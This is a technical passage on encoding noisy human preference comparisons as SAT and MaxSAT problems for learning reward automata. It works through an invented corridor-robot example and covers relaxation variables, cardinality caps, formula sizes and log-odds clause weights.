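Answer (1) puts a^2 over a^1. With two states and two ranks, the variables s(1,2) and s(2,2) record which states have the high rank, and t(a^1,2) and t(a^2,2) do the same for the words. These eight hard clauses connect them:

- ¬x(a^1,1) ∨ ¬s(1,2) ∨ t(a^1,2)
- ¬x(a^1,1) ∨ s(1,2) ∨ ¬t(a^1,2)
- ¬x(a^1,2) ∨ ¬s(2,2) ∨ t(a^1,2)
- ¬x(a^1,2) ∨ s(2,2) ∨ ¬t(a^1,2)
- ¬x(a^2,1) ∨ ¬s(1,2) ∨ t(a^2,2)
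- ¬x(a^2,1) ∨ s(1,2) ∨ ¬t(a^2,2)
- ¬x(a^2,2) ∨ ¬s(2,2) ∨ t(a^2,2)
- ¬x(a^2,2) ∨ s(2,2) ∨ ¬t(a^2,2)

The answer itself adds two hard clauses and one soft clause:

- b_1 ∨ t(a^2,2)
- b_1 ∨ ¬t(a^1,2)
- ¬b_1 (soft, weight 1)

The automaton clauses for the nodes a^1 and a^2 complete the formula, and the other answers share these clauses. Answer (3), for example, also uses the node a^2 and has the same eight-clause pattern for its own two words.

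In the true automaton, state 1 is "at the charger" and has the high rank, so s(1,2) is true and s(2,2) is false. The transitions y(a,1,2) and y(a,2,1) are true. The root is in state 1, so the clauses force a^1 into state 2 and a^2 into state 1. So t(a^1,2) is false and t(a^2,2) is true. Both clauses of the answer are then true with b_1 false, and the answer adds no penalty.

For answer (6), the same transitions put a^5 in state 2 and a^4 in state 1. The clauses b_6 ∨ t(a^5,2) and b_6 ∨ ¬t(a^4,2) can then be true only if b_6 is true, which adds a penalty of 1.

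The example is also a useful test of a new program, because four ways to choose the two transitions and four ways to choose the ranks give only 16 automata to compare. One violates a single answer, the same automaton with the ranks swapped violates five, and the other 14 violate all six. The solver should return the first of these, with an objective value of 1.

With two ranks, each strict answer labels v good and w bad. The corridor data therefore amount to labelled data with contradictions, since answer (5) labels a^5 bad and answer (6) labels it good. With three or more ranks, an answer no longer determines the rank of either word.

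### Why one variable has to cover the whole answer

Without relaxation variables, if each clause of an answer is soft, the solver minimises the number of broken clauses, which can differ from the number of discarded answers.

Suppose the person preferred v to w, but the automaton gives v rank 1 and w rank 3. Three of the clauses for "v over w" are then false. If the automaton gives the words equal ranks, only one is false. In general, if the automaton reverses a strict answer by d ranks, d + 1 of that answer's clauses are false. Making each clause soft separately therefore penalises a reversed answer more than a tie. That penalty could be a deliberate choice, but it isn't the number of discarded answers.

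A second set of corridor answers, also invented, shows the effect. The empty word, a^0, is a run in which the robot never leaves the charger. The user gives six answers:

- a^0 over a^1, a^0 over a^3 and a^0 over a^5, all correct
- a^2 over a^1, also correct
- a^5 over a^4 and a^3 over a^6, both wrong

The true two-state automaton violates the two wrong answers by reversing them. With two ranks, each reversal breaks two clauses, so it breaks four clauses in total. Another two-state automaton gives the high rank to a^0 and the low rank to every run in which the robot moves. It satisfies the three answers about a^0 and makes the other three into ties, so it violates three answers but breaks only three clauses. If every clause is soft, the solver returns this second automaton, which ranks a run that ends at the charger no higher than one that ends at the far end. With one relaxation variable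 for each answer, the penalty is 2 for the true automaton and 3 for the other, so the solver returns the true one.

Other published encodings also apply the penalty to the whole observation. Ulyantsev and colleagues encode each label with one clause per state, and these clauses share a variable that marks the label as wrong. In Parac and colleagues' system, an example can list several facts that a solution must imply and several that it must not, with a single penalty if any of these conditions fails.

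When the answers conflict, Shah and colleagues' program instead extracts a core from the solver and drops the answers in it. This can remove correct answers along with wrong ones, as it would with the core made up of (5) and (6) in the original corridor data. In a test with one automaton from a standard benchmark, the program needed more questions as the error rate rose.

A shared variable can also handle a recording in which the detector missed an event. A practitioner can give each recording u its own variable c_u, add it to every clause of every answer that uses the recording, and add a soft clause ¬c_u. The solver can then discard all of those answers by violating ¬c_u, or discard answers individually. The weight of ¬c_u should normally exceed that of a single answer, since otherwise discarding the whole recording would add no more penalty than discarding one answer about it.

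### What has to stay hard

The clauses for states, transitions and ranks must be hard, because otherwise the solution may not describe an automaton. If the transition clauses were soft, the solver could violate some of them to place the node a^5 in the charger state while the transitions still lead to the far end. Several wrong answers about a^5 would then appear to be satisfied, even though running a^5 through the returned transitions would show that the automaton violates them. Gaglione and colleagues keep the corresponding clauses hard for the same reason. Some of these clauses ensure that the solution is a valid formula, and others ensure that it evaluates each trace correctly.

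These hard clauses always have a solution, because any automaton with k states satisfies them when all the relaxation variables are true. If the solver finds them unsatisfiable before the practitioner adds anything else, the program that generates them contains an error.

Known rules of the task can also be encoded as hard clauses. For example, if breaking a decoration always ends in failure, one state, f, can represent failure. The clause y(break,i,f) for every state i sends the automaton to f, y(l,f,f) for every symbol l keeps it there, and ¬s(f,2) gives f the lowest rank. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) includes a constraint of this general kind in its SAT problem to encode prior knowledge about the reward machine.

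A false rule does more harm than a false answer because the solver can discard the answer but not the rule. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) offers an optional rule that if an event moves the machine into a state, repeating that event leaves it there. This suits many tasks. For instance, picking up coffee a second time makes no difference. The rule is encoded as the clause ¬y(l,i,j) ∨ y(l,j,j) for every symbol l and pair of states i and j.

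This rule is false in the corridor, because a second crossing brings the robot back. If someone added it, every word from a^1 to a^6 would end in the same state. All six answers would become ties, and the solver would discard them however many states the automaton had. A sudden rise in discarded answers after adding a rule is therefore a reason to doubt the rule before blaming the person.

A practitioner can also make an answer a hard constraint by leaving out its relaxation variable. This suits test questions with obvious answers that someone has checked. If two hard answers contradict each other or need more than k states, the formula has no solution, so it is best to solve the hard clauses alone before adding the rest.

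### Summed rewards

For a reward machine with summed rewards, the automaton clauses stay the same, but numbers replace the ranks. Let reward(l,i) be the whole-number reward for reading symbol l in state i, and let total(v) be the sum of the rewards on the path to node v. The total at the root is 0. For every other node v with parent p and incoming symbol l, and for every state i, a hard constraint says:

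- if x(p,i) is true, then total(v) = total(p) + reward(l,i).

A strict answer becomes "b_m is true or total(v) ≥ total(w) + 1", and a tie becomes "b_m is true or total(v) = total(w)". The soft clause ¬b_m stays the same.

The 1 in the strict constraint is a minimum margin. Without it, a machine that gives a reward of 0 everywhere would satisfy every answer. If rewards have no upper limit, the margin excludes no ordering, because scaling up every reward by the same factor widens the gaps and keeps the order. If rewards are capped, the margin can exclude the right machine. Suppose a person prefers one orchid to ten tulips, and one tulip to nothing. A one-state machine then needs a reward of at least 1 for a tulip and 11 for an orchid. If the program caps rewards at 10, fitting a one-state machine requires discarding a correct answer.

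This problem is an instance of MaxSMT, which extends MaxSAT with arithmetic. Gaglione and colleagues note that the general-purpose solver Z3 accepts both hard and soft constraints. Hsiung and colleagues already use Z3 to choose output values, but they treat every comparison as a hard constraint. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022) extends the MaxSAT method for noisy traces to MaxSMT in order to learn formulas about a robot's signals. For each of a pushing robot's four strategies, it used 150 traces of that strategy and 150 traces of the others.

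If rewards come from a small range, an alternative is to use pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over true-or-false variables, with true counted as 1 and false as 0. Each transition gets one variable for each possible reward, with exactly one of them true, and clauses copy the chosen reward to every tree step that uses the transition. Each strict answer then becomes a single inequality, which requires the rewards on the path to v, minus those on the path to w, plus a large constant times b_m, to be at least 1. Steps that the two words share cancel. If rewards lie between −B and B and the words have q unshared steps in total, a constant of Bq + 1 is large enough that the inequality always holds when b_m is true. A tie needs two inequalities with the same b_m.

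For corridor answer 1, everything cancels except the second crossing, so the constraint requires this crossing to earn at least 1 unless b_1 is true. With summed rewards, a one-state machine that gives 1 for every crossing ranks longer runs higher and satisfies five of the six answers. It violates only (3), the correct answer that ranks a^2 over a^3. At two states, the true machine also violates only one answer, the wrong answer (6), so the solver may return either machine. This is a weakness of summed rewards that final-state ranks do not share, so ranks are the better starting point unless there is reason to expect rewards to accumulate.

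With discounting, a trajectory's total also depends on when each event happened. The event word leaves out the empty steps, so two trajectories with the same word can have different totals. The program has to store the time of each event and compute a separate total for each trajectory, with the appropriate power of the discount factor as a fixed coefficient.

### The size of the formula

Let N be the number of nodes in the prefix tree, E the number of event symbols, W the number of compared words, P the number of strict answers and T the number of ties. The table gives the size of the version with final-state ranks. The larger example has 200 strict answers about 100 different words of ten events each, with five symbols, five states and five ranks. Its prefix tree has at most 831 nodes.

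| Part | Variables | Hard clauses | Hard clauses, corridor | Hard clauses, larger example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing nodes in states | kN | N + Nk(k − 1)/2 + 1 | 15 | 9,142 |
| Transitions | Ek² | 2(N − 1)k² + Ek²(k − 1)/2 + Ek | 52 | 41,775 |
| Ranks of states | k(R − 1) | k(R − 2) | 0 | 15 |
| Ranks of words | W(R − 1) | 2Wk(R − 1) | 24 | 4,000 |
| Answers | P + T | PR + 2T(R − 1) | 12 | 1,000 |
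| Total | | | 103 | 55,932 |

The corridor formula has 32 variables and the larger one 4,900. Each also has one soft clause for each answer, 6 and 200 respectively.

Most of the formula describes how the prefix tree fits into the automaton. Heule and Verwer's y variables keep this part proportional to k²N, whereas a direct encoding that compares pairs of tree nodes grows with k²N². The answers and ranks account for only 9% of the clauses in the larger example, so asking more questions about the same words adds few clauses. Longer words add many more, unless they share long prefixes. Doubling the states and ranks to ten roughly quadruples the total, to about 227,000 clauses.

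Carrying the ranks over from states to words keeps the number of comparison clauses small. If each answer referred directly to pairs of states, as in Shah and colleagues' encoding, a strict answer over R ranks would need k²R clauses. In the larger example, the answers would then need 25,000 clauses, while the answers and word ranks together need 5,000 here.

Any automaton satisfies either all or none of the identical answers about a pair, so those answers can share one relaxation variable whose soft clause carries their combined weight. Opposite answers about the pair need separate variables.

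The clause count is only a rough guide to solving time. The states other than the initial one can be numbered in (k − 1)! ways, which is 24 for five states and 362,880 for ten. The solver may search through many of these copies of the same automaton unless symmetry-breaking clauses fix the numbering.

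## Capping the number of discarded answers or minimising it

The solver can satisfy all the hard clauses by discarding every answer, so the number of discards has to be limited. A practitioner can set a cap, K, and use an ordinary SAT solver to find an automaton that violates at most K answers. A MaxSAT solver can instead find the smallest number of discards. A third option is to tolerate a fixed share of errors and add states until the error rate falls within that limit. Published learners do each of these for labelled strings or traces, and the versions below adapt their methods to comparisons.

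### A fixed cap in an ordinary SAT formula

Ulyantsev and colleagues assume that at most K labels in the training data are wrong. Each labelled word v has a variable f(v) that cancels the label when true. If the label is "accepted", the clause ¬x(v,i) ∨ z(i) becomes ¬x(v,i) ∨ z(i) ∨ f(v) for every state i. If the label is "rejected", ¬z(i) replaces z(i) in both clauses.

To limit the number of true f(v), they number the labelled words and add an array with K positions, each holding one of these numbers. Let h(j,v) be true if position j holds word v, and let g(j,v) be true if position j holds v or a later word. Four rules connect these variables:

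- f(v) is true exactly when at least one of h(1,v), …, h(K,v) is true.
- h(j,v) is true exactly when g(j,v) is true and g(j,v+1) is false.
- If g(j,v+1) is true, so is g(j,v).
- If g(j,v) is true, so is g(j+1,v+1).

The g variables are an order encoding, like the one for ranks. For each position, they form a run of true values followed by false ones, and the position holds the word where the run of true values ends. Suppose there are four labelled words, K is 2, and the solver marks words 2 and 4 as suspects. The g variables are then true, true, false, false for the first position and true four times for the second. The last rule keeps the array in increasing order. Without it, the solver could list the same ten suspects in more than 3.6 million orders.

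The number of clauses for the labels and the array grows in proportion to C|V±| + K|V±|, where C is the number of states and |V±| is the number of labelled nodes in the prefix tree.

A true f(v) means that the label may be wrong, so K is only an upper limit on the number of errors. Ulyantsev and colleagues say that each position holds exactly one word, which would mark K labels as suspect even in perfect data. Their listed clauses allow empty positions, but nothing in the encoding favours leaving them empty.

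A cap that is too high can also admit a bad automaton. Of the 16 two-state automata in the corridor, only the true one violates fewer than five answers, so the solver returns it under any cap from 1 to 4. With a cap of 5, the solver may return the automaton that ranks every run backwards.

### From labels to comparisons

The array now holds the numbers of answers instead of words, and the relaxation variable b_m replaces f(v). The clauses for the automaton, the ranks and the answers stay the same.

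Discarding an answer means something different from discarding a string label. A string label concerns one node of the prefix tree, and once the solver has placed that node in a state, the label fixes whether the state accepts. An answer concerns two nodes and, with three or more ranks, fixes the rank of neither. If a label is wrong, the opposite label must be right, but if the answer "v over w" is wrong, w may be better or the two may be equally good.

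Discarding a string's only label leaves that string unconstrained, but if a string appears in several answers and one is discarded, the others still constrain it. For example, after the solver discards corridor answer (6), a^5 must still rank below a^6, and a^4 must still rank above a^3 and a^1.

Noise levels from work on strings therefore do not apply directly to comparisons. Rahmani and Fu's reduction turns labels into answers about every pair of strings. If one of 100 labels is flipped, all 99 pairs that include that string get a wrong answer, out of 4,950 pairs. A cap of one flipped label becomes a cap of 99 discarded answers, and an error rate of 1% becomes 2%. The closer counterpart of f(v) is the variable c_u from the previous section, which switches off every answer about a faulty recording.

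A practitioner who wants b_m to show that the automaton really violates a strict answer can add one clause for every r from 2 to R:

- ¬b_m ∨ ¬t(v,r) ∨ t(w,r)

These clauses require w to rank at least as high as v whenever b_m is true. So if all the answers are strict, the number of true relaxation variables equals the number of discarded answers.

### Setting the cap and counting the discards

The cap should exceed the expected number of wrong answers. If a pilot suggests an error rate of 20%, about 40 of 200 answers should be wrong. If errors are independent, more than 40 answers will be wrong about 46% of the time, and in those cases a cap of 40 rules out the true automaton. A cap of 52, about two standard deviations above the mean, rules it out less than 2% of the time. The margin should be wider if errors cluster by session or by recording.

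At that level the array becomes expensive. For M answers, the clauses that Ulyantsev and colleagues list for it number 6KM − 4K + 2. With M = 200 and K = 52 that is 62,194, more than the 55,932 clauses in the rest of the larger example from the previous section. A running counter is cheaper. Let c(m,j) be true if the solver has discarded at least j of the first m answers. The counter needs these clauses, for m from 2 to M wherever m − 1 appears:

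- ¬b_m ∨ c(m,1)
- ¬c(m−1,j) ∨ c(m,j), for j from 1 to K
- ¬b_m ∨ ¬c(m−1,j−1) ∨ c(m,j), for j from 2 to K
- ¬b_m ∨ ¬c(m−1,K)

The first three carry the count forward, and the last forbids another discard once the count has reached K. Together they give 2KM + M − 2K clauses, or 20,896 in the example.

Both constructions count relaxation variables, so if five identical answers share one variable, discarding all five counts as one discard. To count all five, the practitioner can give each answer its own variable or use a pseudo-Boolean constraint that counts the shared variable five times.

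### Minimising the discards

Let D(k) be the smallest number of answers that any automaton with at most k states violates. A cap of K has a solution exactly when K is at least D(k). A binary search over caps finds D(k) in at most eight SAT calls for 200 answers. MaxSAT finds it in one call, using a soft clause ¬b_m of weight 1 for each answer and no array or counter.

Ulyantsev and colleagues named a translation to MaxSAT as their next step, because it would remove the array. Felix Wallner, Bernhard Aichernig and Christian Burghard later built a MaxSAT learner for noisy execution traces. According to *Publication at ICSE 2024*, a notice about their paper from the LearnTwins research project, the learner ignores as few presumably faulty observations as it can while still producing a deterministic automaton. It inferred the correct models in three industrial cases. In *Active Automata Learning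 with Noisy Data* (2026), Wallner, Aichernig and colleagues turned to active learning, in which the learner chooses its own queries. The code and benchmarks are available in *Active Automata Learning from Noisy Data* (2026). Both projects use observations of behaviour rather than comparisons between two words.

Minimisation is the better default when k is fixed and nobody knows how many answers are wrong. It needs no estimate of the error rate, and it would never return the backwards corridor automaton. It also extends directly to answers with unequal weights.

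Several automata can reach the minimum, though. Even on noiseless data, Ulyantsev and colleagues often found more than one smallest automaton that fitted. For ten-state targets, this happened in 99 of 100 samples of 50 strings, compared with 12 of 100 samples of 250 strings. They list all the solutions by adding a clause that bans each automaton the solver finds, then solving again. For a reward automaton, the clause must ban the combination of transitions and ranks, because the same transitions with different ranks can order words differently. The state numbering also has to be fixed first, or the solver returns renumbered copies of the same automaton. Listing the solutions with a hard limit of D(k) discards shows how far the answers determine the automaton.

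### Tolerating a share of errors

Gaglione and colleagues use their hard and soft clauses in a method that also chooses the size of the formula. *MaxSAT-based temporal logic inference from noisy data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2022) gives the extended version. The method takes a set of traces labelled positive or negative and a tolerated error share κ, and returns the smallest temporal-logic formula that misclassifies at most a share κ of the traces.

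A formula's size is its number of distinct subformulas, so "no water and no wall until the goal" has size 7. One group of variables encodes the operator at each position in the formula and the parts it applies to. Another encodes whether each subformula is true at each moment of each trace. The hard clauses enforce these meanings. Each trace has a soft clause, which is satisfied if the whole formula is true at the start of a positive trace or false at the start of a negative one. If the soft clauses are weighted equally, each weight is 1 divided by the number of traces.

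The search starts with formulas of size 1. It stops if the satisfied soft clauses weigh at least 1 − κ in total. Otherwise, it increases the size by one and solves again. The result also has the lowest error among formulas of the final size.

Gaglione and colleagues point out that if the true formula misclassifies at most a share κ of the noisy labels, the search must stop at or before the true formula's size. An exact search on noisy labels has no such limit.

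The tests used 148 samples generated from a dozen common patterns, such as "this event never happens". Each sample had between 12 and 1,000 traces of up to 15 steps. A second set repeated these samples with up to 5% of the labels in each flipped at random. Each run had a limit of 900 seconds. The exact learners in the table come from earlier work by Daniel Neider and Ivan Gavran. μ is a setting of the decision trees.

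| Learner | Timeouts, no noise | Average size, no noise | Timeouts, 5% noise | Average size, 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact SAT | 36 | 3.76 | 124 | 5.96 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.001 | 47 | 3.47 | 130 | 4.89 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.05 | 27 | 2.86 | 87 | 2.95 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.10 | 26 | 2.59 | 40 | 2.54 |
| Earlier decision tree, κ = 0.05 | 51 | 5.92 | 127 | 9.62 |
| MaxSAT decision tree, κ = 0.05, μ = 0.8 | 23 | 6.77 | 85 | 7.05 |
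| MaxSAT decision tree, κ = 0.05, μ = 0.6 | 7 | 30.91 | 38 | 56.55 |

The improvement comes from the tolerance, κ. At κ = 0.001, the MaxSAT learner is allowed one error in a sample of 1,000 traces and none in a smaller sample, so it has to fit almost everything and times out more often than plain SAT. At larger κ, it can stop at a smaller formula, which saves time because the largest sizes take up most of the running time. When both learners ended at the same size, MaxSAT was usually no faster.

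Tolerance can also make the formula too small. On the samples without noise, the average formula size fell from 3.76 with an exact fit to 2.59 with κ = 0.10. This suggests that the tolerant learner often returned a formula that contradicts correct labels. The averages cover only completed runs, so they compare somewhat different samples. Gaglione and colleagues measured size and time but not how often the learner recovered the original pattern.

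A small change in κ can change both the formula returned and the time needed to find it. For one strategy of the pushing robot, the best formula of size 2 misclassified 19.33% of the 300 traces, and the solver found it in 37 seconds. The best formula of size 3 misclassified 15.67% and took 38 minutes. Lowering κ from 0.20 to 0.19 therefore rules out the first formula, and the search continues to size 3.

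### The decision-tree variant

Large formulas are slow to find, so Gaglione and colleagues also build decision trees from small ones. Each inner node holds a formula. Traces that satisfy it go down one branch and the rest go down the other, until they reach a leaf that gives them a label. At each node, the algorithm finds the smallest formula with a score of at least μ, splits the traces and continues with each part. It stops splitting a node when the rarer label makes up at most a share κ of the traces there. The finished tree misclassifies at most a share κ of all the traces, but it may not be small.

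The algorithm scores each formula by its accuracy after giving each label half of the total weight. The formula "false" then scores only 0.5, and any formula that scores higher must send traces down both branches. Without the weights, "false" would be 99% accurate on one positive and 99 negative traces, even though it sends them all down the same branch. The algorithm searches once with the original labels and once with the labels reversed, and keeps the better formula.

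A lower μ makes each search easier and the tree larger. At μ = 0.6, tree learning timed out on 38 of the noisy samples, compared with 87 for a single formula with the same κ, but the average size rose from 2.95 to 56.55. On the robot data, trees classified all four strategies perfectly, while the search for a single perfect formula timed out.

Comparisons would need a different kind of split, and no published version appears to exist. A small automaton with two ranks could divide the words into a better and a worse group. This would settle, correctly or not, every answer that compares words from different groups, and further automata would handle the answers within each group. The score must reward settled answers, because an automaton can avoid reversing any answers by putting all the words in one group. The combined automaton can also grow quickly, since joining three two-state automata,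 one for the first split and one for each group, can require up to eight states.

### Using a tolerated share with comparisons

Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, expect that almost all learners based on constraint solving could handle noise in a similar way if their solvers allow it. For comparisons with equal weights, a tolerated share κ is the same as a cap of K = ⌊κM⌋, which is κM rounded down. The search increases k until D(k) is at most K. If at most K answers are wrong, the search stops by the time k reaches the size of the true automaton.

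With little data, rounding the cap can change which automaton the search returns. For the six corridor answers, κ = 0.10 allows 0.6 discards, which rounds down to a cap of 0. The search then rejects the two-state automaton, whose single discard is 16.7% of the data, and continues to the six-state automaton that fits the wrong answer. With κ = 0.17, the cap is 1 and the search returns the two-state automaton. Whole-number weights are safer than fractions because a rounding error in a sum of sixths could change the result.

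With comparisons, the search may also never end. Gaglione and colleagues assume that no trace has both labels, so some formula always fits the data perfectly. But human answers can form cycles, and if the lower bound from the audit exceeds K, no number of states is enough. If the bound is at most K, the search ends by the time k reaches the number of nodes in the prefix tree, provided the number of ranks can grow with k.

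Gaglione and colleagues never flipped more than 5% of the labels in their experiments, so κ = 0.05 was certain to cover the noise. A pilot with people gives only an average error rate, so κ needs the same margin as K. A tolerated share is most useful for comparing datasets of different sizes or for an automatic search over k. It cannot show that the first acceptable k is the right one, which has to be judged from how the discard count changes with k.

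### When no automaton fits within the cap

If the formula for k and K has no solution, every automaton with at most k states violates more than K answers. The same is true for any smaller k or K. A practitioner who is confident that at most K answers are wrong can conclude that the true automaton needs more than k states, provided the other hard constraints are correct. Too few ranks or a false task rule could also leave the formula without a solution.

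The main competing method in Ulyantsev and colleagues' tests was an evolutionary algorithm, a heuristic that changes a candidate's transitions at random and then chooses the best label for each state. It can find a good automaton quickly, especially at higher noise levels, but its failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

Ulyantsev and colleagues tested the difference with strings from an automaton that had one more state than the search allowed. They searched for automata with five to seven states, with 1% or 2% of the labels flipped. They left out the evolutionary algorithm because it cannot prove that no suitable automaton exists. The SAT search could prove this, but it ran out of time in the hardest setting, which left the question open just as a failed heuristic search would.

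Few learners that accept noise have this guarantee. Neider and Roy's survey lists five such methods for temporal logic, and only the method of Gaglione and colleagues is certain to find a smallest suitable formula if one exists. For two others, which enumerate formulas, the survey lists only the guarantee that any formula they return is correct. For the remaining two, which are based on neural networks, it lists no guarantee.

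Heuristics can still help find a starting solution for comparisons. For labelled strings, the best label for a state is the majority label of the strings that end there, but comparisons link the states, so the best ranks have to be chosen together. With the transitions fixed, each strict answer becomes an arc between the states where its words end, and choosing the ranks is a minimum feedback arc set problem with only k nodes. For five states, a program can try all 120 orders. Any automaton found this way gives an upper bound on D(k), and a SAT or MaxSAT solver can then prove whether a better one exists.

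Ulyantsev (2015), in *BFS-based SBPs for DFA Identification*, warns that noise also rules out a shortcut used by exact learners, which find a large set of tree nodes that must all be in different states and assign those states in advance. The shortcut relies on the same label conflicts as the redundant clauses that the previous section left out.

### A combined procedure

The procedure below uses SAT to find the first automaton size at which the number of discarded answers is within the cap, then uses MaxSAT to minimise the discards at that size. It assumes that all answers have equal weight and that each has one relaxation variable.

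```
input: M answers, audit lower bound F,
       cap K or tolerated share κ, largest size k_max

if κ is given: K ← ⌊κM⌋
if F > K: return "no automaton of any size fits within K"

for k = 1 to k_max:
    build the hard clauses for k states
    run SAT with at most K of b_1, ..., b_M true
    if there is no solution:
        record "D(k) > K"
    if time runs out:
        record "size k undecided"
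    if there is a solution:
        A ← the automaton in the solution
        run MaxSAT for k states with soft clauses ¬b_1, ..., ¬b_M
        if MaxSAT finds a better automaton: A ← that automaton
        d ← number of answers that A violates when run on the words
        return A, d, the records and whether MaxSAT proved d minimal

return "no automaton found up to k_max" and the records
```

If MaxSAT runs out of time, the automaton found by SAT still keeps the number of discarded answers within the cap. If any size before the final one was left undecided, a smaller automaton might also meet the cap.

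On the corridor data with K = 1, the lower bound is 0, so the search begins. At k = 1, all six answers become ties, and the SAT solver proves that discarding one answer is not enough. At k = 2, the solver finds the true automaton, and MaxSAT confirms that one discard is the minimum.

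## Choosing the clause weights

Counting the discarded answers gives each one the same weight, which is right only if all the answers are equally likely to be wrong. If some are more reliable than others, the soft clauses need different weights, which we can derive with a short calculation.

### The log-odds weight

Suppose answer k is wrong with probability e_k, independently of the others. If the true automaton never ranks two compared words equally, each answer it satisfies had probability 1 − e_k, and each answer it violates had probability e_k. The probability of all the answers is the product of these probabilities.

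Dividing the product by (1 − e_k) for every answer changes it by the same factor for every automaton, so the comparison between automata stays the same. What remains is a factor of e_k/(1 − e_k) for each violated answer. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the most likely automaton is the one that minimises:

- the sum of ln((1 − e_k)/e_k) over the violated answers.

A MaxSAT solver minimises this sum if the soft clause ¬b_k has the weight ln((1 − e_k)/e_k), which is the log-odds that the answer is correct. An error rate of 10% gives a weight of 2.20, 20% gives 1.39, 30% gives 0.85, and 50% gives 0 because the answer is then no better than chance. Above 50% the weight is negative, so the practitioner should reverse the answer and use the weight's absolute value.

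The same weights are standard in the theory of voting. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, trace them to a 1982 result by Nitzan and Paroush that if experts vote independently on a yes-or-no question, weighting each vote by the log-odds that the expert is correct gives the highest chance of a correct decision. No published learner of preference automata appears to use these weights, but the derivation requires only the error model above and the assumption that all automata with k states are equally plausible beforehand.

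MaxSAT solvers usually take whole-number weights. In toulbar2's *Partial Weighted MaxSAT format*, the first integer on each line is the clause's weight. Multiplying the log-odds by 1,000 and rounding gives 2,197, 1,386 and 847 for the first three error rates. With 200 answers, the rounding changes any automaton's total by at most 0.1 on the original scale, far less than the weight of one typical answer.

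### When plain counting is right

If every answer has the same error rate, below 50%, every answer also has the same log-odds weight. Dividing all the weights by that shared value doesn't change the optimum, so the solver can use a weight of 1 for each answer without an estimate of the error rate.

Braverman and Mossel (2007) state the corresponding result for sorting in *Noisy sorting without resampling*. If each comparison between two items is correct with the same probability, the most likely order is the one that disagrees with the fewest comparisons. They also prove that, for n items, this order probably puts every item within a constant multiple of log n positions of its true place. It is usually not exactly right, because the order of two neighbours depends on a single noisy comparison. An automaton can do better on such pairs, since comparisons between other words that end in the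 same two states provide further evidence.

Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, tested learning from comparisons that all had a penalty of 1. Their system, ILASP, learns logic programs by minimising the length of the program plus the penalties of the examples it fails to explain. They used a hidden rule to generate comparisons between journeys, then gave a random share of them the wrong relation. In a test with up to 200 comparisons, 20% of them wrong, the learned rules were over 90% accurate on average. In a second test with up to 100 comparisons, 40% of them wrong, accuracy was just under 80%. The rules ranked journeys by features such as cost and walking distance, so the figures may not carry over to automata.

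### Automata that rank two words equally

The derivation so far does not cover automata that rank both words of an answer equally. Suppose the interface forces a choice and the person picks at random when the words are equally good. Each answer then has probability 1/2. Under an automaton that agrees with the answer, the answer has probability 1 − e, so the penalty for a tie is ln(2(1 − e)) larger than the penalty for agreement.

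| Error rate | Cost of a reversal | Cost of a tie | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.59 | 1.61 |
| 20% | 1.39 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for a tie is always less than half the penalty for a reversal, and never more than ln 2 (about 0.69). Plain counting gives both the same penalty, so it is optimal only among automata that do not tie any compared pair of words.

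The encoding needs a second relaxation variable, rev_m, which is true when the automaton reverses answer m. The clauses for "v over w" keep b_m as before, and the following clauses join them, with the weights for a 10% error rate:

- rev_m ∨ ¬t(w,r) ∨ t(v,r), for every r from 2 to R (hard)
- ¬b_m (soft, weight 0.59)
- ¬rev_m (soft, weight 1.61)

The hard clauses require v to rank at least as high as w unless rev_m is true. If the automaton ranks v higher, both b_m and rev_m can be false. If it ranks the words equally, only b_m must be true, which adds a penalty of 0.59. If it ranks w higher, both must be true, and the total penalty is 2.20. In the larger example from the encoding section, with 200 answers and five ranks, this adds 200 variables and 800 hard clauses to a formula of 55,932.

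Because ties are penalized, the assumed error rate can change which automaton the solver returns, even when the rate is the same for every answer. In the corridor, the true two-state automaton reverses answer (6), and 14 of the other 15 two-state automata rank all the compared words equally. At an assumed error rate of 10%, the true automaton's penalty is 2.20 and the penalty for six ties is 6 × 0.59 = 3.53. At 1%, one reversed answer is less probable than six random answers. The true automaton's penalty rises to 4.60 and the penalty for six ties only to 4.10, so the solver returns an automaton that ranks all the compared words equally.

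If 20% of the answers are wrong but the practitioner assumes an error rate below about 3.6%, an automaton that ranks all trajectories equally will tend to score better than the true one, however many answers there are. A practitioner without a good estimate of the error rate is safer with plain counting.

### Repeated and opposed answers

When a person answers the same question several times with independent errors, the weights add up. Law and colleagues' system does this by giving each copy of an example its own identifier, so a program that fails to explain the example incurs the penalty once per copy. In a MaxSAT formula, n identical answers can share b_m and rev_m, with n times the usual weights.

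Now suppose a person with a 20% error rate prefers u to v three times and v to u twice. The three possible rankings then cost:

- 2 × 1.39 = 2.77 if u ranks higher
- 3 × 1.39 = 4.16 if v ranks higher
- 5 × 0.47 = 2.35 if the two words rank equally

Equal ranks are the best explanation of a three-to-two split, although plain counting puts them last. Reducing the split to a single net answer for u would also give the wrong result, because the penalty for equal ranks would then be 0.47 higher than the penalty for ranking u higher, instead of 0.42 lower. With a four-to-one split, ranking u higher has a penalty of 1.39 and becomes the best explanation.

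### Answers of "equally good"

If the interface lets people answer "equally good", the weights depend on the probability of each of the three possible answers, which a statistical model can supply. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that the models from Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) make a tie more likely when the items are close in value. Davidson's model gives each item a positive merit and makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities of the two strict answers.

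For example, suppose the better word has merit 16 and the worse one has merit 1. Let the tie term be twice the geometric mean of the merits, which gives 2 × 4 = 8. The probabilities are then 16/25 for the correct strict answer, 1/25 for the reversed one and 8/25 for a tie. If both words have merit 1, the terms are 1, 1 and 2, so the person reports a tie half the time and picks each word a quarter of the time.

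The weights are the logarithms of the ratios of these probabilities. A strict answer adds a penalty of ln(0.64/0.25) = 0.94 if the automaton ranks the words equally, and ln(0.64/0.04) = 2.77 if it reverses them. An "equally good" answer adds a penalty of ln(0.50/0.32) = 0.45 if the automaton ranks the words apart. In this example, a reported tie is therefore much weaker evidence than a strict answer. A pilot that records how people answer questions with known relations can supply the probabilities without either model.

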